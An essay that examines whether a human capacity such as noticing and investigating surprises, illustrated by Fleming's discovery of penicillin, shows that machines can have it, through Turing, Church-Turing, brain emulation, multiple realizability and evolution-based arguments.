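# From human intelligence to machine intelligence: does a capacity in one kind of system show that another can have it?

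## What the inference says and the forms it takes

People often argue from human intelligence to machine intelligence. In the simplest version, they reason that because a person can do something, a computer could do it too. In a common variant, they start from a machine that already does some of what people do and conclude that it can do the rest. Philosophers were disputing such reasoning in the seventeenth century, and researchers were still disputing it in 2026. The dispute is about what machines can do, which is a separate matter from whether a machine that did everything people do would also be conscious.

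The ability to notice when something turns out unexpectedly and look into it is a good test case, because people value it and often deny that computers have it.

### Fleming's culture plate

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming was growing staphylococci, a common kind of disease-causing bacterium, in a London hospital laboratory. He reported in *On the antibacterial action of cultures of a penicillium* (1929) that he left culture plates on the bench and examined them from time to time, which exposed them to microbes in the air. On one plate, the bacterial colonies around a large colony of mould had turned transparent and were dissolving. He grew the mould separately in broth and found that the broth could then kill many common disease-causing bacteria. He called the active substance penicillin.

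We can split what Fleming did into four steps. He expected colonies of staphylococci to stay opaque and whole, noticed that they had not, judged that this mattered, and investigated.

A person can take some of these steps and stop. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming recalled that his whole generation of bacteriologists had learned that one microbe can inhibit another, and that an observant one would see a clear case nearly every week. He suspected that this familiarity had held back the study of antibiotics. His own plate struck him as extraordinary enough to demand investigation, and he claimed credit only for not neglecting it. *The Penicillin Myth* (Blake) quotes his colleague Ronald Hare, who remembered that the others in the laboratory "merely glanced" at the plate and forgot it because their own research seemed far more important. These trained bacteriologists saw the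 same plate as Fleming but stopped at the third step.

The fourth step was work. Fleming isolated the mould, let it grow on a fresh plate, and streaked different bacteria in lines running up to it. Some grew right to the edge of the mould and others stopped several centimetres short, so the effect was no accident of the first plate and did not touch all bacteria alike. He tried certain other moulds and they did nothing, so it was not something that any mould does. Behind the experiments lay a guess that the mould was making a substance which spread through the jelly. (Philosophers call the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it abduction.)

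Historians doubt parts of the story. Blake points out that no record survives from 3 September 1928, the day Fleming supposedly found the plate, and that the first notebook entry, of 30 October, describes a planned experiment. Penicillin also has little visible effect on full-grown colonies, and several later researchers failed to reproduce the plate. Hare managed it only by seeding mould and bacteria together and keeping them below 20 °C for four or five days. These doubts are about when and how the clear ring appeared. They don't affect the argument about machines, which relies only on the fact that somebody noticed an odd effect and worked out where it came from.

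### Three arguments from people to machines

Fleming's discovery shows that a trained person can take the four steps. It bears on computers only with a further premise that connects human abilities to machine abilities. People who make this inference rely on different premises, often without stating them.

The computers people now have in mind are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusts. Developers train it to predict text, and then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action, such as running code, receives the result, and continues from there. An agent repairing a faulty program may go round this loop many times, and any of the results may contain something that does not fit, so the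 agent has opportunities to take all four steps, much as Fleming did at his bench.

The most cautious of the arguments is the *existence-proof argument*, whose conclusion is only that something is possible:

1. People notice surprising results and look into them.
2. They do so by means of physical processes in the brain, and a machine could carry out those processes or others that do the same job.
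3. So a machine could notice surprising results and look into them.

The argument depends on premise 2. A critic who thinks that the mind is not physical will reject its first half, and one who thinks that brains do something no computer can do will reject its second. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion is only about some possible machine. It does not establish when or how such a machine could be built, or that any existing machine has the capacity. The mould on Fleming's plate was a similar existence proof. It showed that a substance could kill staphylococci and, as he soon found, leave human white blood cells unharmed. But Fleming tried and failed to concentrate it, and it took more than ten years and a different team to produce it in a form that doctors could rely on.

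The *argument from analogy* aims at a probable conclusion about a particular machine:

1. People notice surprising results and look into them.
2. This agent resembles people in other respects: it follows instructions, writes programs and explains what it has done.
3. Those resemblances bear on whether a thing can notice and investigate surprises.
4. So this agent probably can.

The argument from analogy depends mainly on premise 3, because any two things resemble each other in countless ways, most of them irrelevant. A parrot produces words as a person does, but nobody infers from this that it can hold a conversation. Differences matter too. A person learns to write up an experiment after years of handling physical objects, whereas a language model learns to write from text, and it is an open question whether lacking that experience matters for this ability. The argument from analogy therefore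 gets stronger or weaker as people learn more about what the ability depends on. Most such findings do not affect the existence-proof argument, because it requires the machine to resemble a person only in the result.

Then there is the *inference from one ability to others*:

1. In people, certain abilities go together: those who can do A and B can nearly always do C.
2. This machine can do A and B.
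3. Whatever makes these abilities go together in people also makes them go together in this machine.
4. So this machine can do C.

This form of the inference deserves separate treatment, although one could class it as a special case of analogy, because psychologists can measure the regularity it rests on and people constantly rely on it to judge one another. For example, an employer who reads that an applicant has a chemistry degree assumes, without checking, that she can tell a cracked beaker from a whole one.

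The same habit has led to serious mistakes about machines. Minsky's 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't* recounts that James Slagle wrote a program in 1961 that solved calculus problems well enough to earn an A on an exam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robot programs such as Terry Winograd's could not stack children's blocks and put them in boxes until around 1970. Students who pass such an exam learned to stack blocks years earlier. Slagle's program needed about a hundred facts, while Winograd's needed roughly a thousand fragments of knowledge and more ways for them to interact. Minsky concluded that expert knowledge is often deep but narrow, and that common sense is technically more complicated.

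That history refutes the inference in the form "a machine that can do hard things can do easy ones", but it does not settle whether the inference holds for language models. Slagle and Winograd each built a program by hand for one sort of task, so there was no reason to expect either program to have the other's abilities. A language model gets many abilities from the same training, and these may be more closely linked, or linked in a pattern unlike the human one.

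### Reason as a universal instrument

Premise 3 often rests on an older belief that intelligence is a single general capacity which a thing either has or lacks. René Descartes gave an early statement of this belief in 1637. He held that reason is a universal instrument that can be used on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables people to act. A machine might therefore do many things as well as a person, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from reason.

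Descartes reasoned in the same way about animals. Some animals outdo people at certain tasks. If they did so by reason, he argued, they would have more reason than any person and would surpass people in everything. Since they don't, he concluded that their skill must come from the way their organs are built, just as a clock made of wheels and weights keeps better time than a person can. He thus accepted the inference from one ability to others wherever an ability comes from reason, but denied that a machine's abilities ever do. One can hold the first view without the second.

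In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judge machines as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence: adequate conversation, then gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best language models already meet the first two levels. Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, which are standard tests of specific capabilities under controlled conditions, does not entail general intelligence. The two sides agree on many of the test scores but disagree about premise 3, that whatever accompanies a high score in a person also accompanies it in a machine.

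Some researchers question whether even people fit the description "universal instrument". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun, a leading AI researcher, points to how badly humans play chess, while Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, insists brains are extremely general. Both can be partly right, since a system may be able to learn almost anything given enough time and still be poor at most of what it has not learned.

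### The reverse inference

The same subject attracts an argument that runs the other way:

1. No machine has ever done this.
2. The machines built so far are a fair sample of the machines there could be.
3. So no machine can do this.

Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the claim that machines can do everything he had mentioned, but that no one will ever make one do X, where X might be showing initiative, learning from experience or doing something really new. People usually offered no support for this claim, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from experience. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing objected that such an induction is reliable only if it covers a very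 large part of space and time. Otherwise, people reason like English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also explained why the sample misled. Most machines had very little storage, and until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits was rare. Turing thought that complaining that a machine's behaviour lacks diversity is just complaining that it lacks storage. This amounts to an answer to Descartes. If a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action, it is limited by the number of arrangements it can hold, and engineers can increase that number. However, Turing did not show that storage alone was enough for any item on the list, and refuting a bad argument that machines can never do something does not show that they can. He was careful about this himself. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned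 calculating engine could not originate anything. Turing commented that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe it could, which is a weaker claim than that the engine lacked the ability.

Minsky argued that critics also mistook the limits of their own imaginations for limits on what machines could do. In 1964 his student T. G. Evans finished a program that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures, which many had thought computers could not do. Minsky thought the doubters had assumed that no mechanism could reason by analogy because they could not explain how anyone does it.

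Yet Minsky, a leading advocate of machine intelligence, conceded that most programs of his day did not try to understand what was going wrong, as a person does. They went back to an earlier decision and tried another option. Trying to understand the problem is Fleming's fourth step, and Minsky concluded that programmers should build programs that take it. He ended by saying that nobody knew enough about people or about possible machines to be sure of any difference between them. He meant this for the sceptics, but premise 2 of the existence-proof argument is also a claim about people and possible machines, so the same ignorance ought to lower anyone's confidence in it.

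A newer complaint is that the list of disabilities keeps changing. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of excerpts from the comment by Chen and colleagues, includes their dismissal of hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". This complaint is fair against someone who names a new ability each time a machine achieves the old one, but not against a sceptic who named an ability in advance and is still waiting for it. Turing's objection applies to conclusions about every possible machine, but failures can still be evidence about the agents of a given year, for which a few hundred well-chosen trials may be a large enough sample.

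### Capacity and exercise

A smaller version of the reverse inference is to conclude that a system cannot do something because it did not do it on one occasion. Suppose someone writes "recieve" in a letter, rereads the letter and posts it without noticing the mistake. When asked how to spell the word, she gets it right at once. She had the capacity to spot the mistake but did not exercise it. A *capacity* here is what a system is able to do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. To *exercise* a capacity is to do the thing on an occasion that calls for it.

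Fleming himself may be an example. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) quotes an account by his biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, in which Fleming examined the famous plate, saw nothing interesting and discarded it. The plate escaped the disinfectant by chance, and when a former colleague dropped in, Fleming picked it out of the tray to show him and this time saw something. His knowledge and eyesight cannot have changed much in between, but an observer who had tested him on the first look alone would have concluded that he could not recognise the effect of penicillin. Sand, who is interested in luck, also raises the case of a second scientist, equally prepared, to whom no such accident happens. This scientist would never get the occasion to show the same capacity.

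Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. One clear success, if it was not a fluke, shows that the capacity is there, but one failure shows little, because tiredness, distraction or a badly put question could explain it. Repeated failure under good conditions counts for more, and anyone who defends a capacity by blaming the conditions should be willing to say beforehand which conditions would be suitable. A language model, for example, might point out an odd result when asked directly whether anything looks odd but fail to mention it when given the same results as part of another task, or the reverse.

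Where the three arguments from people to machines succeed, they show only that a machine can have a capacity. Someone who leaves an agent to run experiments overnight also needs it to use that capacity unprompted, because nobody will be there to suggest checking the plate again.

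## Arguments that a computer could in principle do what a brain does

The existence-proof argument depends on the premise that a machine could carry out the brain's processes, or other processes that do the same job. Some philosophers defend this premise by arguing that a computer could imitate the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain does. Others argue that a mental capacity does not depend on any particular material, so a machine could have it without imitating a brain.

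### Emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument from imitation like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI, unless something keeps people from using this ability.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce, approximately, how it behaves. Chalmers expected this to happen within centuries, but his timing makes no difference to whether it is possible at all. (He also gave a second argument, from the fact that evolution produced intelligence.)

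Premise 1 rests on biology. Chalmers calls something a machine if it consists of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and every other organ of the body appears to fit that description. A heart can be a machine in this sense without computing anything. A critic who rejects the premise would have to hold that something nonphysical helps drive the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little reason to think that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

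Premise 2 rests on a claim about physics. If a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can simulate anything those processes make up, including a brain. Chalmers also points out that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things, with no apparent limit.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation at least roughly reproduces behaviour, and for this argument Chalmers measures intelligence only by what a system does and is disposed to do. Suppose engineers emulated Fleming's brain and connected the emulation to a camera and robotic hands. If the emulation was reasonably accurate, it would sometimes pick an odd plate out of a pile and start streaking bacteria towards the mould.

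The emulation argument describes a particular route from a brain to a computer, and we can ask whether anything blocks it. This gives defenders of the existence proof an answer to a simple objection. Critics correctly point out that the existence of a thing doesn't show that anyone could make it in another way or from another material, so a living brain proves only that living brains are possible.

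### What Church and Turing claimed

People sometimes assume that mathematicians proved in the 1930s that nothing does. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no routine method can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To show this, they needed an exact account of what a routine method is. Logicians call such a method *effective*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Jack Copeland gives four conditions for it:

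- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
- A person could follow them, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
- Following them takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Turing described an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of instructions. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes the other machine's instructions on its tape, and ordinary computers follow the same plan. The *Church-Turing thesis* is that if there is an effective method, such as long division, for finding the values of a mathematical function, a Turing machine can compute that function.

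The thesis is therefore about what people can do by rote. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing modelled his machine on such a person at work. The thesis implies nothing about a system that isn't carrying out an effective method, and nobody has shown that the brain carries one out. Copeland coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for arguments that overlook this. Piccinini (2007) explains in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that people commit the fallacy when they combine the thesis with the view that the brain is a mechanism and conclude that the mind is computational, or even just that a Turing machine could simulate it.

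This mistake is easy to make. John Searle, a philosopher famous for denying that running a program is enough for thought, wrote in 1992 that "it follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini reported that he was astonished to find the same mistake in an encyclopedia entry that carried his name.

Some exact rules cannot be followed by any Turing machine, so knowing that the brain obeys laws is not enough to know that a computer can simulate it. A short proof gives an example. All possible computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A function f can then be defined by running program n with the number n as its input. If the program eventually outputs a number, f(n) is that number plus one. If it never does, f(n) is 0. This definition is precise, but no program computes f. If one did, it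 would have a place on the list, say 57, and given the input 57 it would have to output a number one larger than the number it outputs, which is impossible.

Premise 2 therefore needs a stronger claim about the physical world. Copeland discusses one such claim, the *Deutsch-Wolfram thesis*, which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. He names it after David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who proposed similar ideas in 1985. Nobody knows whether the thesis is true. Random events, if there are any, may be an exception. Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying a familiar wave equation can go from a computable starting point to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, but it is unclear whether that starting point is physically possible.

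Such exceptions would damage the emulation argument only if the brain's abilities depended on them. Piccinini sees little reason to think they do, because designs for machines that outdo a Turing machine rely on exotic resources, such as unusual kinds of spacetime, that a small organ is unlikely to have access to. If brains turn out to need randomness, engineers can connect a computer to a physical source of it. The argument also doesn't require the full Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, only that a computer can simulate brains closely enough to preserve their abilities. That narrower claim seems likely to me, given how well numerical methods work elsewhere, but neuroscience could still overturn it. In an earlier edition of *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland left open whether a finished neuroscience would need functions that no effective method can calculate.

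One can accept all this without accepting computationalism, the thesis that cognition is computation or that computation explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that programs can model rocks, rivers and planetary systems, but it doesn't follow that a river computes. A computer might likewise simulate a brain that works in a different way. Piccinini takes seriously the possibility that brains don't compute at all. If they don't, computationalism is false, but premise 2 of the emulation argument may still be true.

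### The double pendulum

A popular objection is that computers can't perfectly simulate things far simpler than a brain, such as a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. If you release it from high up, the lower arm flips with no obvious pattern, and a tiny difference in the starting position soon makes a huge difference to where the arms are. The objection concludes that if a computer can't track two arms, it can't simulate billions of neurons.

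The facts about the pendulum are right. Suppose, for illustration, that any error in the simulation grows tenfold every second. An initial error of δ degrees then reaches one degree after log₁₀(1/δ) seconds. If you measure the starting angle to within a millionth of a degree, the simulation is off by one degree after six seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only three seconds. No realistic improvement in measurement will let you predict the position of the arms a few minutes ahead.

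The difficulty of predicting a double pendulum has nothing to do with uncomputable functions. Given an exact starting position, a computer with enough time and memory could calculate the later positions to any desired accuracy. Piccinini notes that most systems of equations have no general formula as their solution, and that scientists deal with them by computing successive states approximately. For a double pendulum, these predictions diverge from the real motion mainly because nobody can measure the start exactly. Two real double pendulums, built as alike as possible and released together, would also soon move differently, but nobody would conclude that the second one couldn't do what a double pendulum does.

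A good simulation can still reproduce the pendulum's typical behaviour. The simulated arms swing gently when released low and whirl when released high. Over many runs they flip about as often as real ones, and if the program includes friction, they take about as long to come to rest.

Reproducing a cognitive capacity requires less than exact prediction but more than matching typical behaviour. Exact prediction would be needed to know what Fleming would be thinking at a particular time, but not to have his ability. Fleming himself would have had different thoughts if he had slept worse. Matching his typical behaviour comes closer, but it isn't quite enough, because there is a correct answer to whether a colony has dissolved, whereas there is no correct place for a pendulum to be. An emulation that flagged plates at random, but as often as Fleming did, would match his averages and still lack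 his ability, because its responses would not depend on what was on the plate.

People couldn't rely on abilities of this kind if they were as delicate as the pendulum. A brain is never in exactly the same state twice. Its temperature, blood supply and cell firing all vary, yet someone who can spot a misspelt word on Monday can usually spot it on Tuesday. An ability that survives these disturbances should also survive simulation errors of a similar kind and size.

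A brain emulation might fail because of a systematic error. A simulated pendulum never stops if the programmer leaves out friction, however precisely she measures its starting state. Similarly, an emulation may never learn if she leaves out a process that the brain needs for learning. Nobody has a complete list of the processes that matter, and this gap seems more worrying than chaos.

### Whether complex systems resist modelling

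Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no model of the brain could be good enough. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which in outline runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
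3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. So it is impossible to engineer human-level intelligence.

In the sense used by Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over its behaviour loses information about it. They argue that no predictive model fits the data from such a system, and that even an approximate model will drift exponentially away from reality. They compare building a human-level AI to building a perpetual motion machine.

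Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse "nobody knows how to do this" with "nobody could do this". A proof of impossibility would, like the proof that no program computes f, assume that the thing exists and derive a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith mostly survey current methods and explain why each falls short. To argue that mathematicians won't find better ones, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance impossible. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the problems that calculus solved. He also quotes the claim that complex systems are algorithmic from a textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of such systems.

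Rapaport also disputes premise 2. Landgrebe and Smith require an AI that works in the real world to make exact predictions, but he argues that people manage without making such predictions. A self-driving car that had some serious accidents would still be worth having if it had fewer than human drivers do. He adds that every model leaves things out, including the ones in our heads, and that we couldn't act if we tried to take in everything. He also doesn't accept that engineers must copy the brain. He thinks most AI researchers want to reproduce what it does by whatever method works.

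Rapaport has the better argument about impossibility, but he doesn't show that a good enough model exists, and that standard may be hard to meet where mistakes can do serious harm. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a machine that responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that a person under pressure might respond badly too. We would need to test how often machines and people do so, because a general argument about complexity can't settle it.

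### The same capacity in different materials

Those who argue that a machine could be intelligent without copying the brain usually appeal to *multiple realizability*, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental capacity. Hilary Putnam made the classic case for it in 1967, in a paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States*. He argued against the theory that a mental state such as pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true, every creature that can feel pain, including people, lizards and octopuses, would have to be capable of the same physical state. Putnam thought this very unlikely because their nervous systems differ so much. The theory would be false if even one mental state that people and octopuses share, such as hunger, had different physical bases in the two animals.

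Putnam proposed that mental states are defined by their roles, a view known as functionalism. Hunger, for example, is roughly whatever state arises from lack of food and leads an animal to look for some. If functionalism is right, a silicon system could have a mental state, provided that something in the system can play that state's role.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), doubt that the brain sciences contain as many examples of the same job being done in different ways as philosophers have assumed. For them, a physical difference counts only if it changes how the job is done. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count as different ways of pulling a cork, because the metal makes no difference to how they work, but a single-lever corkscrew and a winged one do. Many supposed examples from biology fail this test. Experimenters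 have rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could use it to see. But the rewired tissue came to resemble ordinary visual tissue, so it seems to have done the same job in much the same way, though the ferrets didn't see as well as normal ones.

Rosa Cao raises a different problem in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022). What a part does limits what it can be made of, and the limits tighten as its job is described in more detail. If a neuron's only job is to send a pulse when it receives enough input, a simple circuit could replace it. But neurons also respond to chemicals diffusing through the surrounding tissue, grow and lose connections, and change with temperature. An artificial part that did all this, at the right speed and in the right amounts, would have to share many of a neuron's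 physical properties, and perhaps few materials other than living tissue could.

The simplest version of noticing a surprise is detecting that something differs from what was expected. Household smoke alarms do this in two ways. In one type, smoke disturbs a small electric current through the air. In the other, smoke particles scatter a beam of light onto a sensor. These two alarms would pass Polger and Shapiro's test, and neither contains anything like a neuron, so at this coarse level different materials can detect a difference from what was expected.

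Unlike a smoke alarm, Fleming drew on years of experience with bacteria to judge that the odd culture plate mattered. Nobody knows how much of the brain's fine detail such a judgement depends on. Cao's argument makes it doubtful that a silicon device could share every functional detail of a human brain. But just as an aeroplane can fly without feathers, a machine could judge well without sharing all those details.

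However, the more coarsely we describe the capacity, the less a machine has to resemble a brain to have it, and the less we can learn about the machine from brains. If a program detects anomalies by a different method from the one people use, we have no reason to expect it to have the other abilities that accompany anomaly detection in people, or to miss the things people miss. Multiple realizability therefore helps the existence-proof argument but weakens the inference from one ability to others.

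### Searle on simulation and duplication

Searle accepts that machines can think, and Rapaport quotes him as saying that our bodies with our brains are machines. But Searle denies that running the right program is enough for thinking. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The man's answers might be as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer following a program doesn't understand either. He added that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of a mind to be a mind, any more than we expect a simulated storm to leave anyone wet.

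Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the man in the room gives good answers, so it is no evidence that a computer will fail at any task. Chalmers can set it aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. The point that a simulated storm produces no rain is more relevant, because it raises the question of when a simulation does the real job. Rapaport holds that it sometimes does, especially when the job is handling information. For example, a simulated pocket calculator produces real answers.

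Noticing is more like calculating than like raining, because a simulation of it can produce a real result. If an emulated bacteriologist looks at a real plate through a camera and reports that the colonies near the mould have dissolved, the report is as useful as Fleming's would be. Investigating, however, requires contact with the thing being investigated. An emulation that streaked simulated bacteria across a simulated plate would discover only what followed from its programmers' assumptions about mould, so it would need real mould to find out about penicillin. An agent that repairs software already has the contact it needs, because it runs the real code and gets real errors back.

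### Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from mathematics that people can do something no computer can. Kurt Gödel had proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some true statement of arithmetic can't be proved from it. Lucas reasoned that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so whichever axioms a computer works from, the mathematician can do something it can't.

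The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. A set of axioms that captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove would be enormously complicated, and no one could tell at a glance whether it was consistent.

Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism and suggests that it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers also replies that, in that case, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. Some machine could then match the brain, though an ordinary computer might not. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematicians, a computer might still be able to notice an unusual culture plate, as Fleming did, because his discovery didn't involve proving anything about axioms.

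### Some machine, under some program

None of these objections shows that a computer could not notice and investigate surprises, and there is fairly good reason to think that one could. The brain appears to be a physical mechanism, nobody has found a process in it that computers can't approximate, and people's abilities can tolerate some inaccuracy. This is not proof, because the relevant physics and neuroscience are unfinished.

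Even a proof that a computer could do what a brain does would establish only that some machine could do it. A universal computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so enough of the hardware that runs a language model today could run an emulation of Fleming's brain. The emulation argument gives us reason to believe that a suitable program for that hardware is possible, but not that a language model is such a program, because developers do not copy language models from anyone's brain.

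## Arguments about whether evolution's result can be reached by design or learning

A program that notices and investigates surprises as Fleming did might exist among the possible programs, as the emulation argument suggests, and still be out of reach for anyone with a realistic amount of time, data and computing power. Finding it might be like guessing the forty-digit code to a safe. Anyone who enters the right digits can open the safe, but a burglar who tried a billion codes a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

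In 2010 Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software rather than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. How hard they are to find depends on how rare they are and how well people can search. Evolution's search has already succeeded, since it produced people.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument for AI starts from that success:

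1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by a mechanical and non-miraculous process.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. Evolution also provides evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce, which a living brain alone doesn't. Natural selection has no foresight. Random changes arise, and those that help organisms reproduce tend to spread. Engineers can plan ahead and carry a good idea from one design to another, so it seems they should be able to match a blind process.

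Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success in producing intelligence shows that the problem isn't very hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. This assumes that whatever isn't hard for evolution isn't extremely hard for engineers. Support for that assumption has to come from what engineers have achieved, not from the history of life. Anyone who already thinks engineers could solve even the problems that would defeat evolution doesn't need the argument.

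In the other version, engineers repeat what evolution did by running a *genetic algorithm*, a program that generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best on some test, varies them and tests the results, over and over. This takes less ingenuity but a lot of computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

One estimate of the computation needed to replicate the evolution of intelligence assumes that engineers could skip the evolution of cells and start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm. Here a test might mean simulating a brain while it develops, learns and acts, so the total depends on how many neurons there were to simulate.

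About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons in the world. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To fit a billion years into one year of computing, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life:

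10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Other models of the neuron are cruder or far more detailed, so Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their figures for single neurons imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The most powerful supercomputer of the day reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would bring the supercomputer only to about 10³¹.

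The computation actually required could be much smaller, because natural selection is a wasteful way to get intelligence. Much of it acts on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites. A cleverer brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection may not favour it. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and set tests of steadily increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such improvements would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and this version of the argument depends on the answer. But evolution took place in a physically realistic world, while engineers would have to simulate one or find out whether something simpler would do.

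Developers of language models start from text written by people whose intelligence has already evolved, instead of rerunning evolution. This may be an enormous shortcut, so they could need less than the estimate.

### Why our own existence may tell us little

Both versions also assume that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so wasn't hard. Shulman and Bostrom object that our evidence is subject to a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some cases can be observed. Only planets where intelligence arose have anyone to observe the result. Suppose intelligence takes so much luck that it arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent observers on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on most planets.

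In a hypothetical universe with a million planets that have life, intelligence evolves on one in ten of them under the Easy hypothesis and one in 100,000 under the Hard hypothesis. We start by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Our evidence is that intelligence evolved on our planet. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds by the ratio of the probability of this evidence under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

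If we treat Earth as a planet drawn at random from the million, the evidence has a probability of 1/10 under Easy and 1/100,000 under Hard. This 10,000 to 1 ratio raises the probability of Easy to about 99.99%.

But we didn't draw Earth at random, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligent life. The *self-sampling assumption* is a rule that allows for this. It tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who actually exist. On either hypothesis, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and both hypotheses stay at one half. (There is also a chance of about 1 in 22,000 on Hard that nobody evolves anywhere, which tips the balance very slightly towards Easy.)

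A rival rule, the *self-indication assumption*, treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. We should expect about 100,000 civilisations if Easy is true and 10 if Hard is true. If all civilisations have the same population, the ratio is again 10,000 to 1, and the probability of Easy returns to 99.99%.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication supports Easy with almost no empirical evidence, even without fossils, and some people find that objectionable. The rule also handles infinity badly, because it makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you if you think there is any chance of it. A commenter on the forum post *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that this is a reason to be careful with infinity rather than a fault in the rule.

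Under self-sampling, the selection effect makes Hard and Easy tie only if there are so many planets that observers were almost certain to appear on at least one of them, even under Hard. If only a thousand planets had life, the existence of any observers would have a probability of about 1% under Hard but be practically certain under Easy, so our existence would favour Easy by about 100 to 1.

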